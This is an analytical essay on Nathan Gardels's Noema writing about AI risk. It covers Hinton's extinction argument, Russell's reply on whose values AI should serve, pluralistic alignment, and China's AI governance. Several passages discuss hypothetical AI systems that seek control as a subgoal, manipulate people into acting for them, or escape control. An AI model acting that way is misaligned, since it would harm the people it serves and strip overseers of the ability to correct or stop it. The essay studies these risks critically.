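These multiply to about 5 percent. Someone who expects alignment to be easier and puts the third premise at 10 percent gets about 1.3 percent. Carlsmith later raised his own total to above 10 percent. The numbers are guesses, but two people can use them to find which premise they disagree about, which they can't do with Gardels's continuous story.

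LeCun objected that AI systems were dumber than cats and that it was "preposterous" to think they threatened anyone, according to the Financial Times. Hinton called him "a bit naive". The comparison with cats has become less convincing, and it did not address Hinton's warning about future systems.

A stronger objection is that most tasks are limited. An agent booking a hotel gains nothing by taking over a bank, and trying to do so would risk failing at the task. But developers increasingly want agents to do long, open-ended work, and an agent running a company for ten years would always find extra money and computing power useful. How strongly real systems would respond to that incentive is an empirical question. Hinton has acknowledged that the discussion was mostly theorizing, and wanted governments to make companies run experiments, while AI is still less intelligent than people, on how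 it might escape control.

### Whether people could stay in charge

Hinton ends his argument with the claim that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. Gardels reported this correctly, but preceded it with a quotation in which Hinton concludes that "now machines are smarter than us". The quotation doesn't fit the rest of the lecture, in which Hinton described superintelligence as still to come. Hinton thought GPT-4 already knew far more than any person, which is a narrower claim.

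People often control others who are cleverer than they are. Politicians direct physicists, and most professors have a boss. But these differences in intelligence are small, and laws and salaries constrain both sides. Nobody knows whether such arrangements would still work if the gap were much larger.

The philosopher Jennifer Nagel offered a more hopeful objection at an event with Hinton in 2023. She suggested that smarter machines might find people interesting and take our side, the University of Toronto reported. They might, but interest doesn't guarantee protection, since people find tigers interesting and have still destroyed most of their habitat.

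The July 2023 Noema essay by Agüera y Arcas, Blake Richards and their colleagues raises a more practical objection, that a rogue system would face physical obstacles. Hinton's answer is that such a system could get people to do the physical work. In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, he said that a model that has read all of Machiavelli will be very good at manipulation, and "if they can't directly pull levers, they can certainly get us to pull levers". This seems right, but manipulation takes time and can fail, so the objection keeps much of its force.

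In December 2025 Noema also published The Politics Of Superintelligence, which objects to the extinction framing on political grounds. It is fair to ask who gains when the public believes that a few companies are building something all-powerful, and three signers of the 2023 statement ran such companies. But a prediction can be true even if it serves someone's interests, and Hinton is a poor target for this suspicion because he gave up his position at Google.

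### What the note shows about Gardels

Gardels raised none of these objections and proposed no policy. He may have been following Hinton, who told the Financial Times, "I'm not preaching a particular solution, I'm just preaching the problem." But Hinton did want about 30 percent of AI researchers to work on safety, up from roughly 1 percent at the time, and he called it "completely crazy" to release large models openly. Gardels mentioned neither view, though he ended with Hinton's statement that the most urgent research question is how to ensure that superintelligences never want to take control.

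Gardels also wrote that the "worst nightmare" would be for bad actors to hack the most powerful models, and gave Hinton's example, "like Trump or Putin". Reports of the lecture suggest a different emphasis. Lofthouse listed fake videos, lost jobs, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, cybercrime and deliberate pandemics, but wrote that Hinton ranked the threat from superintelligences above them all. Bad actors also don't need to hack models that companies release openly.

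Gardels shows his opinion most clearly when he praises Hinton. He credited Hinton with "step-by-step rigor" and called him "more in the know than most — and thus more concerned than most". The "thus" implies that knowledge leads to alarm. But LeCun, whom Gardels had quoted at length only a year earlier, knew as much about neural networks as almost anyone and wasn't alarmed.

The note is good evidence that by early 2024 Gardels took the extinction argument seriously and trusted Hinton to explain it, but weak evidence that he expected extinction. He gave no probability of his own and left out Hinton's estimate of 10 percent within 20 years. Only months earlier, in the Oppenheimer note, he had seemed to agree that a rogue AI was unlikely to wipe people out. These positions are compatible, because he could think extinction improbable and still want the public to understand the risk.

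### Hinton's position in 2025 and 2026

Hinton has since become somewhat more worried about the odds and a little more hopeful about a remedy. In a talk recorded in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe within 20 years, which he called a gut feeling. In October 2026 he estimated that superintelligence was only about ten years away, according to Kronen Zeitung's *KI-Pionier* (2026).

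Hinton's forecasts deserve some caution. In 2016 he predicted that radiologists would stop reading scans within five years, and he has admitted that he was wrong. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked his predictions in 2026. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported Hinton's answer and noted that he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

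Hinton still relies on the subgoal argument. He addressed a briefing for senators at the US Capitol on 16 September 2026, and Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quoted his warning that even without a bad actor, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want ...". Gardels misstated this step of the argument.

The hope comes from an exception to the last step of his argument. A baby is much less intelligent than its mother but gets her to feed and protect it because evolution has made her care about it. Since 2025 Hinton has proposed that developers try to give AI a similar concern for people. In his Vienna Gödel Lecture of October 2026 he called for carefully chosen training data, for nurturing AI's care for people, and for regulation, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* (2026). *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) investigates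 how neural networks might learn care and preserve it.

Nobody yet knows how to do this in a superintelligence. If, as Hinton himself argues, competition favors the systems that grab the most resources, a caring system could lose to a selfish one. The proposal probably also needs an authority that can stop selfish systems from being built, and that is a better reason for a global containment body than any in Gardels's note.

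## Whose values: the 2024 exchange with Stuart Russell and the notes since

Gardels ended his note on Hinton by asking how to keep superintelligences from ever wanting control. Two months later, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, he asked which human values they should serve. He argued that people have never agreed on one conception of the good life, so developers have no single set of values to align AI with. The later note came out on 26 April 2024, according to *To which values should an A.I. be aligned?* (2024), a New Savanna blog post that reprinted its opening.

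### The evidence for Babel

Gardels mainly contrasted Silicon Valley with China. He traced Silicon Valley's values to the sovereign individual of the Judeo-Christian West, and China's to Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist ideas of social interdependence. He admitted that this risked "reductive essentialism", or reducing a whole culture to one supposed essence, and said he was taking the risk for brevity.

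Gardels illustrated Silicon Valley's values with an early mission statement in which OpenAI called for AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and to spread as broadly and evenly as possible. He illustrated China's with a rule that the country's internet regulator announced after Alibaba released a generative model in 2023. The rule required AI-generated content to embody "core socialist values" and banned anything that subverts state power or undermines national unity.

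Neither document supports the contrast very well. OpenAI was describing who should have AI, and distributing it evenly is as much an egalitarian hope as a libertarian one. In the passage Gardels quoted, the Chinese regulator wrote about socialism and the state and drew nothing from Confucius or the Buddha. A government also has little reason to ban opinions that nobody holds, so although the rule is good evidence of what the Party wants, it is poor evidence of what Chinese people believe.

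Gardels had once asked Kai-Fu Lee, a leading AI entrepreneur in China, whether censorship there would stop language models from reflecting reality accurately. Lee replied that every culture censors something: the Chinese state suppresses criticism of the Party, Western culture discourages some speech about race and gender, and Islamic countries forbid blasphemy. His reply doesn't answer the question, since all three kinds of censorship could distort a model. Lee also treats social disapproval as if it were a law.

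Gardels reused the same answer two years later, in *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. In 2024 he had paraphrased Lee, labeling Western censorship "woke" and describing how each *Grossraum*, or great cultural space, will adjust its models. In 2026 he quoted nearly the same sentences as Lee's own words, but without "woke" and *Grossraum*. Readers can't tell from the two versions what Lee said. *Grossraum* is also a loaded word to leave unexplained, because the German jurist Carl Schmitt used it in the late 1930s for a region that one great power dominates. In Schmitt's sense, the dominant power decides what is acceptable, which fits the Chinese rule better than Gardels's account of Confucian culture does.

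Gardels relied on Arthur Mensch, of the French AI company Mistral, for differences within the West. Mensch had told The New York Times that American models were shaping how people understand the world, and that French and American values differ "in subtle but important ways". Gardels gave no example of such a difference, and Mensch's company competes with the models he was criticizing. If French and American values do differ this much, it is harder to believe in a single Western outlook, or a single Chinese one. New Savanna also mentioned India, the Middle East, Africa and the Pacific.

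Gardels concluded that aligning AI with "universal values" must above all mean recognizing a plurality of beliefs and worldviews. But respecting other people's worldviews is itself a universal value, and the regulator he had just quoted rejects it. Gardels didn't explain what an AI should do when it serves people who reject that value.

### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter a year earlier, thought Gardels was attacking a straw man. Gardels printed Russell's reply at length in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell said nobody he knew in alignment research believed in a single universal set of values to put into machines. He thought trying to install values would be dangerous folly, because they are so hard to get exactly right and a mistake could be catastrophic.

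Russell sent Gardels a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which he traced the confusion to two meanings of the word "value". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. In economics and AI research, value is roughly the same as utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell meant the technical sense and favored the word "preferences". He wanted machines to learn which life each person would prefer and to treat their own predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

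The uncertainty matters a great deal for safety because it gives the machine a reason to defer to its owner. Suppose a machine estimates that a plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks first, and the owner vetoes the plan whenever it is bad, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. So the machine does better by asking, and for the same reason it does better by letting the owner switch it off. A machine that was certain of its goal would gain nothing from asking, and Hinton's argument about control as a subgoal would apply in full. The calculation assumes that the owner can recognize a bad plan, which gets harder as plans get more complicated.

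Russell thought it was reasonable to ask for billions of individual preference models, since Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles. The comparison is weak because a Facebook profile helps predict what someone will click on, and people click on many things that would not be part of the life they would prefer.

Russell was more convincing about moral dilemmas. He wrote that dilemmas have good arguments on both sides, that the survival of the human race is not a dilemma, and that machines could get most real dilemmas wrong without catastrophe. A Confucian and a libertarian can disagree about the good life and still both want to stay alive, so this is a good answer to the opening of the Babel note, where Gardels had moved straight from the fear that AI might become our master to the question of whose values it should follow.

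### Adding up utilities

Russell accepted Gardels's conclusion about plural beliefs but called the problem "far from impossible to handle". His example was a simple utilitarian AI, which chooses the action that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. If an action affects only Chinese people, the AI's choice will reflect their values, and likewise for Americans. Russell put "supposedly" or "supposed" in front of each nation's values.

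An AI must choose between building a shared hall and laying out private gardens for a hypothetical group of 60 communitarians and 40 individualists. Each communitarian gets a utility of 8 from the hall and 3 from the gardens. Each individualist gets 2 from the hall and 9 from the gardens.

| Plan | 60 communitarians | 40 individualists | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall for everyone | 480 | 80 | 560 |
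| Gardens for everyone | 180 | 360 | 540 |
| Hall for the communitarians, gardens for the individualists | 480 | 360 | 840 |

Russell is right if the groups live in different towns. The AI can then give each group what it wants without anyone having to decide which way of life is better, and the sum is far higher than under either uniform plan.

If they share one site, the hall wins 560 to 540, and each individualist gets 2 instead of 9. If each individualist valued the gardens at 10, the gardens would win 580 to 560. Nobody can reliably measure that one-point difference, because behavior alone can't show how strongly one person feels compared with another. Doubling all of a person's utilities would leave every choice they make unchanged.

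The result also depends on the rule. A planner who cares most about whoever ends up worst off would choose the gardens, since everyone then gets at least 3, while the hall leaves 40 people with 2. This planner and the utilitarian one know the same things about people's preferences but disagree because they have different ideas of fairness.

Population also matters, because China has about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 340 million. If the two populations wanted opposite things, Americans would on average have to care roughly four times as much to prevail. Russell acknowledged that such conflicts require trade-offs, whether the decision falls to an AI system, the UN, the Berggruen Institute, Microsoft or God. That's true, but each would probably make different trade-offs, and people who ask whose values an AI will have usually want to know who will decide.

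Russell added that one person's right to life trumps another's religious belief in killing them "every time". Simply adding up gains and losses doesn't guarantee that. If 1,000 believers each gained 1 from a killing and the victim lost 500, the total would rise by 500. Russell said the right to life limits how much weight we might give such beliefs, but somebody has to build that limit in, and it is a universal value, though an excellent one that most cultures would probably accept.

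### What remains of Gardels's point

Russell corrected Gardels on one important point. Russell's machine would model people one at a time, so it would represent a dissident in Shanghai or a communitarian in Ohio by her own values rather than her country's. This removes the essentialism for which Gardels had partly apologized.

But the models companies sell differ from Russell's machine. Companies typically train one model for everyone, adjust it toward the answers that human raters or other models prefer, and often write principles for it. Anthropic published principles for its model Claude in May 2023, some of them taken from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. So Gardels had described a position that alignment theorists like Russell reject but companies partly adopt.

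Researchers in pluralistic alignment study how AI can serve people whose values differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three ways a model might do this. It could present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular group's perspective on request, or give different answers in the same proportions as a given population. They found evidence that standard alignment training can make models worse at matching the proportions in a population.

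Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related problem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Developers often train a model on comparisons from many raters without recording why the raters disagree. The researchers proved that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The result can be very different from the one reached by adding up utilities. In the shared site example, the hall would win by 60 votes to 40 even if the individualists cared a hundred times more about their gardens.

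Russell knew about these difficulties. In the same month as the Babel note, he co-wrote *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* with Vincent Conitzer and others. They recommended social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its most famous result, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, is that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of conditions that all look reasonable. Developers can still pick a good method, but they have to decide which condition to give up, and they can't settle that with data about preferences.

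Gardels didn't defend his original argument. He wrote that it was important both to air the public's anxieties and to invite the people who build AI "to dispel or confirm them". When he returned to the subject in 2026, he again discussed Lee's cultural zones.

### Questions for Harari

Gardels interviewed Yuval Noah Harari shortly before the 2024 American election, for *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. Some of his questions were closer to statements of his own views than to premises adopted for the interview. He told Harari that "the most worrying thing about AI" is its appropriation of language and of the ability to construct stories that bind societies together. Gardels had quoted this argument from Harari in 2023 and now made it himself.

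He also asked whether people should worry more about AI in the banal tasks of large bureaucracies than about a single general intelligence, and whether Harari had any faith in the tech companies' promise to hit a kill switch. He then asked what people could do "preemptively to retard the proliferation" of AI through human systems. This last question is closer to a call for slowing down than anything in his two notes of 2023, but it concerns how widely people use AI, while the pause letter was about training.

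In another question, Gardels suggested that fragmented democracies, rather than China, might turn out to be on the wrong side of history. He argued this at much greater length in 2026.

### China in the notes of 2026

The note in which he reused Lee's answer dates from around mid-2026 and is about open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and retrain the models. Andrew Ng, whom Gardels quoted for much of the note, said that Chinese open-weight models had spread widely in Africa, and that a model's answer about Tiananmen Square in 1989 will reflect the values of the country it comes from. Gardels wrote that diversity drives the spread of these models, because people can adapt them to local circumstances.

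This is a more practical answer to the Babel problem than either he or Russell gave in 2024, since a country that dislikes a model's values can change them. But a criminal can remove its safeguards in the same way. Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, told Noema that developers should make safeguards that "evil people" can't undo. Nobody has found a reliable way to make such safeguards once the weights are public.

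Gardels also discussed Schmidt's "no-surprise rule", under which the United States and China would tell each other before training something completely new at the frontier. This was progress, because in 2023 he hadn't said what the two governments should agree on. He compared the rule to the transparency about nuclear arsenals late in the Cold War. It would be useful mainly as a first step, because it wouldn't limit anything and each side would need a way to check that the other had reported everything.

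Gardels was much more alarmed in *Why China Will Rule AI*, published on 22 September 2026. He described AIs "demonstrably capable of escaping their programmed confines" and argued that open societies have no institution with the authority to control them. Scientists and popes warn without effect, legislators are slow, and the public feels helpless. The Chinese Communist Party does have that authority, he wrote, and will "resolutely thwart" any superintelligent threat to its rule.

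He later defined alignment in China as ideological alignment with the Party. This is more accurate than his 2024 account, in which he derived Chinese values from Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist thought.

His evidence that the Party will succeed is weaker. It consists largely of an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, about threats to political and ideological security, cybersecurity, espionage and "military struggle". These are mostly threats from people using AI against the state. Chen's article shows that the Party intends to control what AI says and who uses it, which is a different problem from controlling a system more intelligent than its makers. The Party can order a company to stop training a model, but no order can guarantee that someone will discover how to align one. And if Chinese companies keep publishing the weights of their best models, a practice Gardels had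 described only months earlier, the Party can't take back copies already downloaded abroad.

### Universal ethics and the post-human

In *Introducing Noema Issue VII*, dated 21 August that year, Gardels also proposed that AI and genetic engineering may be bringing on a new Axial Age. The philosopher Karl Jaspers used that term for the period more than two thousand years ago when Confucianism, Buddhism, Greek philosophy and the Hebrew prophets all emerged. Gardels quoted the sociologist Robert Bellah, who thought those breakthroughs made universal ethics possible, and cited the historian Karen Armstrong, who saw the Golden Rule as their common discovery. Gardels didn't connect this to the Babel note, but the two are hard to reconcile. If separate civilizations arrived at the same rule, developers have at least one widely shared value to start from.

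On 9 October, in *We Are Already Post-Human*, he first asked whether people will be able to control AI, then what "human" means. He reported the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's view that people have always thought and decided together with their surroundings, from gut bacteria to computer chips, and the writer Kevin Kelly's view that people and machines are already fusing. Gardels added that this symbiosis "blurs the line of who or what is in control".

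Dependence and loss of control are different, even if Hayles's view may blur the line between them in theory. A hospital depends completely on electricity, but the power grid has no goals of its own. Redefining "human" also won't help an engineer determine whether a particular system would let people shut it down. Hayles's view does raise a difficulty for Russell, though. If machines help shape what people want, a machine meant to satisfy their preferences could do so by making those preferences easier to satisfy.

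His author page also lists an item for 23 October with the subtitle "Ten deep dives into the fundamental questions that AI poses". Gardels probably didn't write it as an essay, since Noema (2026) had used the same subtitle on 29 September for a reading list credited to its editors. The list includes essays on careers, the middle class, sharing AI's wealth and machine consciousness, along with an interview in which Schmidt discusses when to "pull the plug". It also includes *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the essay that objects to talk of extinction, but not Gardels's note on Hinton.

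### Calls to slow down

Debate over the pace of AI development had meanwhile resumed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Russell, Hinton and Harari signed it. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

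Gardels addressed the question in one sentence of his September essay, writing that open societies can at most expect the AI companies to slow down voluntarily, and he doubted even that. He didn't say how long a pause should last or what anyone should do with the time, and he had just dismissed the executives' calls for regulation, which he suspected were a ruse to keep out competitors. Anthropic's delay two months later was a very small example of the kind of voluntary pause he had in mind. But he was probably too pessimistic about governments. As Ng mentioned in Gardels's note on open models, the White House had recently cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and restored it only after a review. A government that can do that to a finished model could probably find a way to delay a training run too.
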